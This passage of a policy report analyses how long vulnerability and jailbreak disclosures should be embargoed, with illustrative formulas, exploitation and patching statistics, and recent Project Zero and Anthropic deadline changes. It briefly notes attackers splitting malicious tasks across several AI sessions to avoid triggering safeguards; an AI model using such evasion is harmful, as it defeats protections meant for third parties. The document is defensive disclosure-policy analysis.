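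An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose waiting makes a patch cheaper to produce, because the vendor can do the work without paying overtime. On day t, waiting one more day saves the vendor $120,000 divided by t. Attacks on unpatched users cause losses of $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears only a tenth of these losses.

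With no deadline, the vendor releases the patch on day 120, when the daily saving from waiting has fallen to $1,000, its own share of the daily losses. The best release date for society is day 12, when the saving equals the full daily loss of $10,000. Once the flaw is public, the vendor's share rises to $5,000 a day, so after day 24 it would rather release the patch than keep waiting.

| Deadline | Vendor releases the patch | Days public with no patch |
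|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | 0 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 0 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 0 |
| Day 24 | Day 24 | 0 |
| Day 10 | Day 24 | 14 |

The best deadline here is 24 days. A longer one lets the vendor delay, and a shorter one exposes users without producing the patch any sooner. The planner can't get the patch by the ideal date, day 12, because even after publication the vendor loses only half as much each day as society loses while the flaw is still secret.

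Arora and colleagues extend the model in two ways. First, they let the vendor choose the quality of the patch, with more users installing a good patch than a bad one. A longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch, which weakens a common argument vendors make for more time. Second, they let some users protect themselves with a workaround once they know about the flaw. Publication then does less damage, so the planner shortens the period further. But workarounds can also raise the total harm, because the users who adopt them leave those who can't worse off.

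The model applies best to a single vendor that can fix the flaw but has been putting it off. To use its result, a finder would need to know how quickly the vendor could fix the flaw and how much of the damage the vendor bears, and finders seldom know either. A jailbreak's victims may never have used the product, so the developer may bear even less of the loss than a software vendor would, except through regulation or bad publicity. That strengthens the case for a deadline but makes the developer's response harder to predict.

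Cavusoglu and co-authors model the same problem as a game between a coordinator, a vendor and users, and find that a deadline is not always what prompts the vendor to release a patch. The numbers above illustrate two ways this could happen. If the vendor bore all the losses, it would release the patch on day 12 with or without a deadline. If it bore only a hundredth of them, it would miss a 24-day deadline and release the patch on day 240, leaving users exposed for seven months after the deadline passed. A deadline works on vendors between these extremes, but it is hard for the finder to know which kind of vendor has received the report.

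*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds an attacker who makes choices. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, users decide whether to install it, and a hacker looks for flaws to exploit. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily find a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. In that case the hacker would probably have found the disclosed flaw anyway, so the update reveals little. If searching is hard, the update shows the hacker where the flaw is and leaves users who don't install it worse off. If AI tools have made searching much easier, as Project Zero believes, the model supports earlier disclosure than it would have a few years ago.

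### EternalBlue and the cost of a leak

Governments also have to decide whether to disclose a security flaw that they could use for spying. The US has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide this since 2010. In 2014 Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, listed some of the questions officials ask, including how widely the system is used, how much harm an adversary could do with the flaw, whether the government would notice someone else exploiting it, and how likely others are to rediscover it. He said there were no hard and fast rules for weighing the answers.

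A timing model can combine them by taking the total intelligence the government expects to gain by day T and subtracting the damage it expects others to do with the flaw by then. The best day to disclose is when this difference is largest, which is normally when another day's intelligence is worth as much as another day's expected damage. If the damage grows faster than the intelligence from the start, the government should disclose at once. Even a rough date can be useful as a deadline for officials to review the decision.

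EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency built on a flaw in Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years. Microsoft released patches in March 2017, presumably after a warning from the agency, and on 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool. The WannaCry malware then used the same flaw to disrupt businesses and hospitals around the world. Many of them had not installed the patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

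The timing model allows several explanations. The intelligence may have been worth the damage, though officials are unlikely to have foreseen and accepted harm on that scale. They may have considered rediscovery but ignored the risk of a leak. Or they may have included every factor and got the numbers wrong, for instance by overestimating how quickly users install patches. Since the value of the intelligence is secret, outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

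The agency's silence differed from an ordinary embargo because it kept the flaw from Microsoft, as well as the public, for years. If a flaw leaks before the vendor knows about it, work on a fix has not yet begun. Once the vendor has released a patch, a leak does much less harm, because users who have installed the patch are safe. A leak to everyone at that stage only ends the embargo early, much as publication would. A leak to a few attackers is harder to deal with, because the finder may believe the flaw is still secret and keep waiting.

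Fast patching also has opposite effects in the two cases. A government that wants to use a flaw can more safely keep it secret for longer if a fix would reach users quickly in an emergency, while a finder who stays silent only to give users time to install the fix can publish sooner.

### A simple rule for the length

The same marginal reasoning gives a formula for the ordinary embargo. The formula is an illustration with invented numbers and is not part of any developer's or coordinator's policy. It covers what security teams call soak time, the extra days of silence after a fix starts to reach users, meant to let them install it. The time needed to make the fix is added to this.

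The formula has five inputs:

- S is the severity, measured as the harm from one successful attack.
- a0 is the number of attacks per day before publication, if every user were still exposed.
- a1 is the number of attacks per day after publication, on the same assumption.
- w is the cost of one day of silence to everyone who could have used the information.
- h is the exposure half-life, the time in which the share of users still open to the flaw falls by half.

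After t days, the share of users still exposed is 2^(−t/h). Attacks cause expected harm of S × a0 × 2^(−t/h) a day if the finder stays silent and S × a1 × 2^(−t/h) if the finder has published. One more day of silence therefore prevents harm worth S × (a1 − a0) × 2^(−t/h), and costs w. At first the harm prevented is usually larger, but it halves every h days while w stays the same. The finder should publish when the two are equal, which gives:

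T = h × log2( S × (a1 − a0) / w )

If the ratio in brackets is below 1, silence costs more than it prevents even on the first day, and T is zero.

Suppose each successful attack on a flaw does $50,000 of harm, no attacker knows the method yet, and publication would lead to 0.8 attacks a day if everyone were still exposed. Publication would then cost up to $40,000 a day. If silence costs the public $5,000 a day, the ratio is 8. Since log2(8) is 3, the embargo should last three half-lives, which is 90 days if the share of people still exposed halves every 30 days.

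| Case | Ratio | Half-life | Length of embargo after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 8 | 30 days | 90 days |
| Ten times the severity | 80 | 30 days | about 190 days |
| Attackers already attack at half the post-publication rate | 4 | 30 days | 60 days |
| Attackers already attack at three quarters of it | 2 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Attackers already attack at seven eighths of it or more | 1 or less | 30 days | 0 days |
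| Starting example, with a fix that takes effect almost at once | 8 | 1 day | 3 days |

The numbers chosen for the starting example happen to give 90 days, the software industry's usual period. With a half-life of 20 days, the result would be 60 days.

The severity axes from the previous section supply some of these inputs. Capability gain and breadth contribute to S. Ease of weaponization affects a1, because an attacker who needs weeks to turn a description into a working attack will attack less often. Discoverability affects a0. When a technique is already public, a0 equals a1 and the best embargo length is zero, regardless of severity.

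Small errors in the length add little to the expected cost. In the starting example, the best embargo has a total expected cost of about $670,000, counting both the cost of silence and the attacks that follow publication. An embargo that is 30 days too short costs about $730,000, and one that is 30 days too long costs about $710,000. Publishing on the day of the fix costs $1.73 million. A finder who gets within a month of the best date therefore gets most of the savings the formula can offer, and the choice between 85 and 95 days matters little.

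### How each input changes the answer

The embargo grows with the logarithm of severity, so each doubling of severity adds one half-life, however severe the finding already was. If each level of the CJS scale is four times as serious as the one below, moving up a level adds two half-lives. That is 60 days for slowly patched software with a half-life of 30 days, and two days for a fix with a half-life of one day. A millionfold increase in severity adds about 20 half-lives.

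The half-life multiplies everything else, so it deserves more of the finder's attention than the severity rating. Overestimating S by a factor of two makes the embargo one half-life too long, while overestimating h by a factor of two makes the whole embargo twice as long as it should be. The half-life is also often measurable, by counting how many systems still run the old version.

If the cost of silence grows in proportion to severity, severity cancels out of the formula. This is plausible whenever the people in danger could protect themselves, because they lose more by not knowing about a worse flaw. Project Zero's view that severity should not set deadlines would follow from this assumption, although the team has its own reasons. Part of the cost of silence is probably fixed and part grows with severity, in which case the embargo has a maximum length. Suppose the cost of a day of silence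 is always at least a sixteenth of the harm that a day of silence prevents at the start. The initial ratio of harm prevented to cost then can't exceed 16, so with a 30-day half-life the embargo can't exceed 120 days.

Attackers may also rediscover the flaw during the embargo. The formula assumes that a0 stays constant, but rediscovery raises it toward a1, so each day of silence prevents less harm. Suppose the gap between the two rates halves every 30 days, as does the number of exposed users. The benefit of silence then halves every 15 days, and the 90-day embargo in the starting example falls to 45 days. Rediscovery shortens the embargo just as faster patching does, even though it leaves users less safe.

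Publication can speed up patching, because some users install a fix only when they read about the flaw. This also shortens the embargo. If publication halved the exposure half-life, the harm it caused would last half as long, so a1 would count for half as much in the formula. The embargo in the starting example would then be 60 days. If attackers were also already active at half the post-publication rate, the finder should publish as soon as the fix is out.

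The biggest complication is the time before the fix. A deadline meant to hurry a slow vendor should be shorter for a more severe finding, because each day without a fix does more harm. The best deadline in the earlier slow-vendor example was 24 days. If every attack did ten times as much damage, the vendor would feel its share of the losses sooner, and the best deadline would be about two and a half days, provided the vendor could work that fast. If the patch takes at least ten days to make, a deadline shorter than that would only expose users.

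Severity can therefore shorten one part of an embargo and lengthen the other. In that example, if silence costs $5,000 a day, the ratio in the formula is again 8. For software with a 30-day half-life, the embargo lasts 24 days before the fix and 90 after it, or 114 in total. At ten times the severity, the total rises to about 192 days, nearly all of it after the fix. With a half-life of one day, the total is 27 days, and ten times the severity cuts it to about nine. This suggests that the most severe jailbreaks of hosted models should usually have shorter embargoes than less severe ones, while the most severe software flaws might need longer ones. This conclusion assumes that a deadline speeds up the fix, which needs to be tested against field evidence.

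The formula can also give a separate length for each layer of detail, so a finder can choose length and breadth together. Suppose a notice naming the affected product would add $2,500 a day to the harm from attacks and benefit the public by $5,000 a day. The ratio of harm to benefit is one half, so the finder should publish the notice at once. A general description of the method might add $20,000 a day in harm and bring the same $5,000 benefit, which gives 60 days at a 30-day half-life. Working attack code might add $40,000 a day in harm and bring only $1,250 in benefit, since few people other than attackers need it. The finder should withhold it for 150 days.

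This calculation depends on exposure falling over time. If no fix exists, the half-life is infinite, and a day of silence prevents as much harm on day 1,000 as on day 1. If that benefit outweighs the drawbacks of a day of silence, the finder should withhold the details indefinitely. Otherwise, the finder should publish immediately. The formula gives no length in between unless something else changes, such as the attackers' knowledge or the defenders' preparations.

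## What is known about the speed of attackers and of patching

The formula in the previous section requires a finder to estimate how often attackers will strike with and without publication, how quickly users will install a fix, and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary software, and much of it comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they count. These companies have measured patch uptake in great detail. There are far fewer measurements of rediscovery and of how fast AI models can turn a patch into an attack, although the recent cuts in disclosure deadlines are based on both.

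### How soon attackers strike

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks came three days after disclosure on average, and 71% of the exploitation fell within the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, has a much larger sample and finds slower attackers. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using between January and June, whatever year the flaw became public. The median gap between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 80 days. Attackers had used 23% of the flaws by the day of publication and 39% within a month, but for 30% the first evidence came more than a year after publication.

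The two results are compatible. Rapid7's sample is small, contains only severe flaws and is probably weighted toward recent ones. A flaw published in August can enter a third-quarter count only if attackers exploit it within weeks, so a sample of recent flaws will show fast exploitation regardless of how quickly attackers usually act.

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, has the longest series of figures for the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives the figures up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the two latest. A negative number means attacks began, on average, before the patch was released.

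| Series | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean days from patch to first attack | 63 (2018–19), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimate) |
| VulnCheck | Median days from publication to first attack | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck | Share attacked by the day of publication | 24% (2024), 29% (2025), 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median days from publication to a place on CISA's list of exploited flaws | 8.5, falling to 5 in 2025 |

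The Mandiant figures are easy to misread because a few very early attacks can pull an average below zero. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws five days after the patch and an eleventh 182 days before it, as happened with one Windows flaw. The mean is −12 days, although ten of the eleven flaws were exploited only after the patch. The dates are also rough, because the first date of exploitation often never becomes public, or is known only to the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Mandiant's cases also come from its investigations of organisations that attackers had already broken into, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025 (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

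The trend toward faster attacks is probably real, since three companies find it with different methods. It is less clear whether attacks have kept getting faster in the first weeks after publication, which matter most for an embargo. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, against comparable counts of 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Much of the fall in its median must therefore come from flaws that attackers first exploited after the first month. The share attacked by publication day rose in 2025 and fell back in 2026. That measure is also weak because VulnCheck dates publication from the day a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and some flaws were public earlier elsewhere, as VulnCheck's researcher Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine. Rapid7's last series has a similar problem, because it partly measures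 how quickly CISA updates its list.

### Most flaws are never attacked

All these samples include only flaws that attackers exploited, and the great majority of flaws are never exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the number published, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose by 45%. AI is responsible for much of the growth in published flaws. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

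The finding that 71% of exploitation starts within a week covers only flaws that are exploited, so it does not mean that a published flaw has a 71% chance of attack within a week. On VulnCheck's numbers, 1.4% of published flaws are exploited and 39% of those are attacked within a month, so about one published flaw in 185 is attacked within a month. This figure is rough, because the exploited flaws and the published flaws are not the same group, and some flaws published this year will first be attacked in 2027 or later. It is also a minimum, since nobody observes every attack. On the decoy machines it runs, VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA's official list contained only 12 of those 61.

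So far, flaws found with AI seem no more dangerous than others. VulnCheck matched 1,061 of them against its records and found attacks on 14, or 1.3%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic alone. These flaws are recent, however, and attackers have had little time to exploit many of them.

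Because the base rate is low, a1 in the formula, the attack rate after publication, is close to zero for most flaws and high for a few. The finder has to work out which group a flaw belongs to. In Rapid7's sample, 34 of the 43 flaws required neither a login nor any action by the user, and a third of VulnCheck's were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. A flaw with those features should be given a much higher a1 than one that works only on an unusual configuration.

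The attack rate before publication, a0, is harder to estimate because it depends on attacks that nobody has noticed, though these sometimes come to light later. According to Help Net Security, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft had a patch, and three more began after the patches shipped in July 2025. If the five groups attacked equally often, a0 was 40% of a1. That ratio would shorten the embargo after the fix from 90 days to 68 in the previous section's starting example.

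### From patch to working attack

A patch discloses information about the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the program's old and new versions to see what changed. For years that comparison took skill and time, which is why soak time was useful. If attackers can now do it in minutes, they learn as much from the patch as they would from full publication. The ratio in the formula then drops below 1, and the embargo should end when the fix comes out, even if users are slow to install it.

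Silvanovich believes that this has nearly happened. In her post announcing Project Zero's new deadlines, she calls it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers exploit a flaw as soon as it is patched, and she warns that soak time can create a false sense of secrecy. Her team is well placed to judge, since it finds flaws with the same tools and now reports several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. But that is evidence about finding flaws, and her post doesn't include measurements of how long a model takes to turn a patch into a working attack or how often it succeeds.

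Verizon made a similar claim when it announced its 2026 breach report, saying that AI had cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. That may be true of the fastest attackers, but it can't be true of the typical case, given VulnCheck's median of 80 days.

The nearest thing to a measurement is CyberGym, an academic benchmark. In its main task, a model receives the unpatched code and a description of a known flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. A patch usually gives an attacker at least as much information. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. CyberGym's main score doesn't measure whether a model can complete an attack by getting past a modern operating system's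 defences and turning a crash into control of the machine.

Up to June 2026, the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had not jumped, as it should have if attackers were already using AI to turn patches into attacks on a large scale. Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence team, said in October that a real surge in AI-driven discovery had not led to a surge in exploitation. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

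Two explanations fit this evidence. Attackers may be slow to adopt tools that already work, in which case the jump is coming and Project Zero is right to plan for it. Or attackers may already have more usable flaws than they can exploit, in which case faster tools change little. A controlled test would help separate the speed of the tools from the habits of attackers. It would give several models the same set of recent patches and record how many working attacks each produces and how many hours that takes. In the meantime, a finder can run a small version of this test by giving a public fix to a few widely available models and asking what it repairs. If their answers identify the flaw right away, further silence hides little from anyone who thinks to ask a model.

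### How fast users install fixes

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report draws on the largest dataset about patching. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning and automated patching, supplied more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record tracks one flaw on one machine until it is fixed, and all the flaws are on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that in 2025, 35% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon.

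In the same research, the median instance still closes nine days after a scan detects it, but the typical organisation now takes 43 days to finish patching a listed flaw, up from 32. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the second figure as time to full resolution, which explains the gap, because an organisation is finished only when it has fixed its last machine. Abbasi blames volume for the slowdown, since the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Part of that growth comes from Qualys covering more organisations.

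The exposure half-life can be calculated from the full curve, though neither number is itself a half-life. If a share p of systems is exposed on one date and a smaller share q is exposed d days later, the half-life over that period is d × ln 2 / ln(p/q). Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that 85% of instances were open when CISA listed the flaw, 63% after a week, 33% after about three weeks and 12% after 90 days. The half-life is about 16 days over the first three weeks and about 47 days from then to day 90.

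The same report gives the median time to fix individual flaws, which is roughly each flaw's half-life because half the systems are still vulnerable at that point.

| System | Evidence | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate systems, flaws on CISA's list, first three weeks | 85% open, falling to 33% | 16 days |
| The same systems, three weeks to 90 days | 33% open, falling to 12% | 47 days |
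| Spring, a framework for Java programs (Spring4Shell) | Mean of 266 days, 5.4 times the median | 50 days |
| F5 network equipment | Median of 231 days | 230 days |
| Cisco network equipment (IOS XE) | Median of 232 days | 230 days |
| ActiveMQ, software that passes messages between programs | Median of 530 days | 530 days |
| Devices past the end of vendor support | No patch | None, until someone replaces them |

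The situation in the last row is common. Of 181 flaws in routers, firewalls and similar devices that attackers exploited in 2025, 42.5% affected devices that were past support or probably past it, according to VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026). Supported devices of this kind are also often patched late or not at all. SecurityWeek reports that, in Verizon's 2025 report, organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in VPNs and internet-facing equipment by the time Verizon stopped counting, and the median time to fix was 32 days. If that median covers only the flaws that got fixed, as seems likely, then only about a quarter of all the flaws were fixed within 32 days.

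Internet-wide scans check systems from outside, so they include organisations that pay nobody to track their patches. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, tracked several flaws using data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. For most of them, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line, then slowly levelled off. Every sharp drop came from owners retiring old machines rather than from a burst of patching. Shodan can also list a patched system as vulnerable when a distributor adds the fix to an old version without changing its number.

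When patching follows a straight line, the half-life is not constant, which changes when the finder should publish. With the starting example's ratio of 8, the finder should publish once the exposed share is down to an eighth. That takes 90 days if exposure halves every 30 days, but only 52 if half the systems get the fix in the first 30 days and the rest follow at the same steady pace. On the Qualys curve, patching slows down over time, so the exposed share reaches an eighth after about 87 days, not the 48 days given by tripling the early half-life. A finder who estimates the half-life from the first fortnight of patching will therefore often publish too early.

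A worse problem is that some systems never get the fix. If 9% never do, exposure never falls below 9%, and the formula gives no end date for any ratio above about 11. It makes little sense to withhold the general description of a flaw for the sake of people who will not patch, because other people need it. Withholding working attack code for their sake makes more sense, and the finder may never publish it.

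All the Qualys figures probably make patching look faster than it would be during an embargo. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and the listing gives administrators a reason to hurry. A fix released quietly, with its details withheld, gives them no such warning. Qualys also has a commercial interest in showing that manual patching can't keep up, though this is less likely to bias its basic counts than the conclusions it draws from them.

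### When somebody else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 are the usual starting point for estimating how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors didn't know about, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other widely used software, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. Much of the difference comes from the samples, since RAND's flaws had been selected for being useful in secret, while the second study counted flaws in products that many researchers were searching at once.

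If rediscovery is spread evenly over the year, these rates imply a 1% to 5% chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days. This barely affects soak time, since even a rate of 20% a year shortens the starting example's 90-day embargo by about two days. To shorten it by nine days, rediscovery would have to reach about 20% within 90 days, and to shorten it by 30 days, about 65%. A modest rise in the rate would therefore hardly matter here, and the question for 2026 is whether AI has raised it several times over. Rediscovery matters more before the fix, when every user is exposed and one malicious rediscovery can do all the damage.

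Project Zero and Anthropic, which have both just shortened their deadlines, say the rediscovery rate has risen. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The claim is plausible, because people who run similar models on the same code will tend to notice the same things, but neither organization publishes a rate that a finder could put into a formula.

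The number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger doesn't show how often others find the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck reads the rise in duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that others are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, but the number jumped because Anthropic went through its records and marked the repeats. A finding that matched an issue already known to others would instead appear among the 419 withdrawn entries, which also include retractions and edits, or have a note on its published card.

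Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so Anthropic's models have often found the same bug more than once. Another group running comparable models on the same projects would presumably find many of those bugs too. But the share of duplicates can't be used as a rediscovery rate, because some may come from repeated scans of the same code or from one bug that causes several different crashes.

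The best evidence of outside rediscovery is a smaller count by VulnCheck, which in September found 18 published findings that a maintainer had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger then marked 202 findings as fixed, so if all 18 were among them, about 9% of the fixed findings had been patched before Anthropic's report. This sample can't represent the whole ledger, because findings are usually published once they are fixed, even if someone else fixed them. It also doesn't show that an attacker found any of the flaws, and a maintainer can remove a bug by accident while rewriting the code around it. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing, for each finding it reports, whether the maintainer already knew of it and how old the finding was at the time.

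### How much repair work vendors can absorb

A deadline makes a vendor faster only if the vendor has spare capacity. By Anthropic's count, as of 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, about 12%, and had replied to 3,635 of the reports. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, including the reported ones. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

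By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days it reported about 21 more flaws a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

In May, Anthropic said the patch count was low partly because most reports were still early in their 90 days. That no longer explains the low count for flaws reported by then, which all passed the 90-day mark in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them in more than five months. The true share may be somewhat higher, since Anthropic says it probably undercounts patches, and some of the early reports turned out to be duplicates. If a fifth were duplicates, the 629 patches would cover at most about half of the remaining flaws.

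Anthropic said in its May update, quoted by skybrian, that high- and critical-severity bugs found by its Mythos Preview model took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such bugs by then, so the average covers the quickest 14% and isn't a reliable estimate of how long a fix will take. It does show that some maintainers can fix a serious flaw within two weeks, which is relevant to whether a 30-day deadline is feasible.

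Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had run out of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Part of the load is sorting good reports from bad. The Center for Internet Security says backlogs of reports led to the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, including one for the widely used tool cURL. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's newer scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent cURL findings that no human had checked. Of 34 published reports, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The share accepted is far below the 94% that outside firms confirm, but those firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer would never treat it as a security problem.

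This makes the slow-vendor model from the previous section less useful for open-source projects. In that model, the vendor could release the patch sooner but delays because it bears little of the harm. A volunteer with 40 open reports may already be working as fast as possible, so a shorter deadline for one flaw delays the fix for another. The vendors that Project Zero consulted also worried that strict deadlines would cause bugs with deadlines to be fixed before more serious bugs without them. A finder can check whether a project is overloaded by asking how many reports are open and how old they are. Sending a proposed patch with the report is likely to save more days than setting an earlier deadline.

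### What carries over to jailbreaks

All these figures apply to flaws that a model finds in ordinary software, whether or not somebody had to jailbreak the model first. They apply much less to the jailbreak itself.

The patch-uptake figures don't apply to hosted models, because users don't have to install anything. Open-weight models resemble the unsupported routers, but nobody seems to have published a curve showing how fast their users move to newer models.

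Exploit timing is a poor guide to jailbreaks for a different reason. An attacker with a software flaw spends part of the 80 days building an attack and finding victims who run the vulnerable program. Anyone who has an account with the developer can use a jailbreak published as a working prompt, so the first attempts could come within hours. The 1.4% base rate may also be a poor guide. Most software flaws go unused partly because attackers can choose among tens of thousands. A universal jailbreak of a leading model is much scarcer, so the chance that someone uses it after publication is probably far higher. But if equally powerful jailbreaks are easy to get, one more adds little, and the capability gain that the severity scales measure becomes the deciding factor.

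There also seems to be no public catalogue of jailbreaks used to do harm, comparable to CISA's list. Rapid7 found attackers splitting a malicious task across several AI sessions so that no single session would trigger the safeguards. This shows that getting past safeguards is part of real attacks, but Rapid7 did not report how often it worked.

Developers hold the data that would fill most of these gaps. After somebody publishes a jailbreak, the developer of a hosted model can search its records for the first use by anyone else and count the attempts per day before and after it changes the safeguards. That would give a0 and a1 directly. Bounty programmes also receive the same jailbreak from more than one person. The share of reported jailbreaks that a second person reports within 30 or 90 days would be a rediscovery rate much like the one Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated for software.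 A developer could publish these figures without describing any technique.

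## Choosing a fixed deadline, a negotiated one or none

A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor knows the date and believes the finder will keep to it. Some organisations that regularly report software flaws set the same deadline for every flaw, some give worse flaws a shorter deadline, and others settle each date with the vendor. Several open-source projects allow two weeks at most, or treat any flaw found with AI as public from the start. Many of these rules changed during 2026, mostly because AI models now find so many flaws.

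### One deadline for every flaw

Until November 2026 Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they did, waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Under its new rule, "Full X", the team publishes X days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero tried something similar in 2020. IT Pro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes a trial in which the team waited the full 90 days even when the vendor had fixed the flaw sooner, partly so that vendors would write more thorough patches and more users would install them. According to Anderson's *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, vendors complained that they had too little time, and the team then added the 30-day grace period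 that it has now removed.

Silvanovich removed them partly because she thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, a claim discussed in the previous section. Her other reason is that the old rule required the team to agree with the vendor on whether a bug counted as fixed and whether the vendor qualified for extra time, which often took several rounds of messages per bug. That was manageable with a few bugs a year per product, but not with several a week. It is especially hard to tell whether a bug is fixed when the code runs only on the vendor's servers, or when the vendor switches off a feature instead of patching it. The team will still record whether a fix exists, but the date no longer depends on it, so both sides can automate the process.

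The table shows when a flaw's technical details become public under the old and new Project Zero rules and the Anthropic policy described below, if nobody grants an extension.

| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 50 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
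| Project Zero, Full 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic from 2027, high or critical severity | Day 50 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic from 2027, other flaws | Day 50 | Day 45 | Day 45 |

Full 90 keeps any flaw fixed before day 60 private for longer than the old rule did, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a patch reveals a flaw's details, though the problem shrinks as X falls. At X = 30, a vendor that patches on day 10 gives its users 20 days to install the fix, while one that patches on day 29 gives them one day. The rule therefore rewards vendors for writing and delivering fixes quickly.

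Any fixed deadline sometimes means publishing a flaw that has no fix. Google Project Zero (2019) has long argued that this does little harm. Its reports usually cover only one flaw in the chain an attacker needs, so building a working attack takes a lot of extra work, and people able to do that work could find flaws of their own. The team also publishes very few unfixed flaws. Both points look weaker now. Silvanovich herself writes that AI has made flaws faster to exploit, and more vendors will probably miss a 30-day limit than missed a 90-day one.

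The gradual schedule is partly a response to this. Vendors told the team that an immediate cut would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while the vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a company with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

### Shorter deadlines for worse flaws

For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix those of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix the rest. If the fix arrives in time, the company generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. The old periods were 90 days for every flaw and 45 days after a patch (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

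The more severe flaw gets the shorter embargo, which fits the slow-vendor calculation from the section on working out a length. The 30 days after the patch do not depend on severity, although Anthropic may extend them when a fix is unusually hard to install or an unusually large number of systems need it. Both are reasons to expect a long exposure half-life.

Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines. She argues that a flaw's severity determines how much users suffer if attackers find it, but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably put off fixing a minor bug, but attackers can still find it in the meantime.

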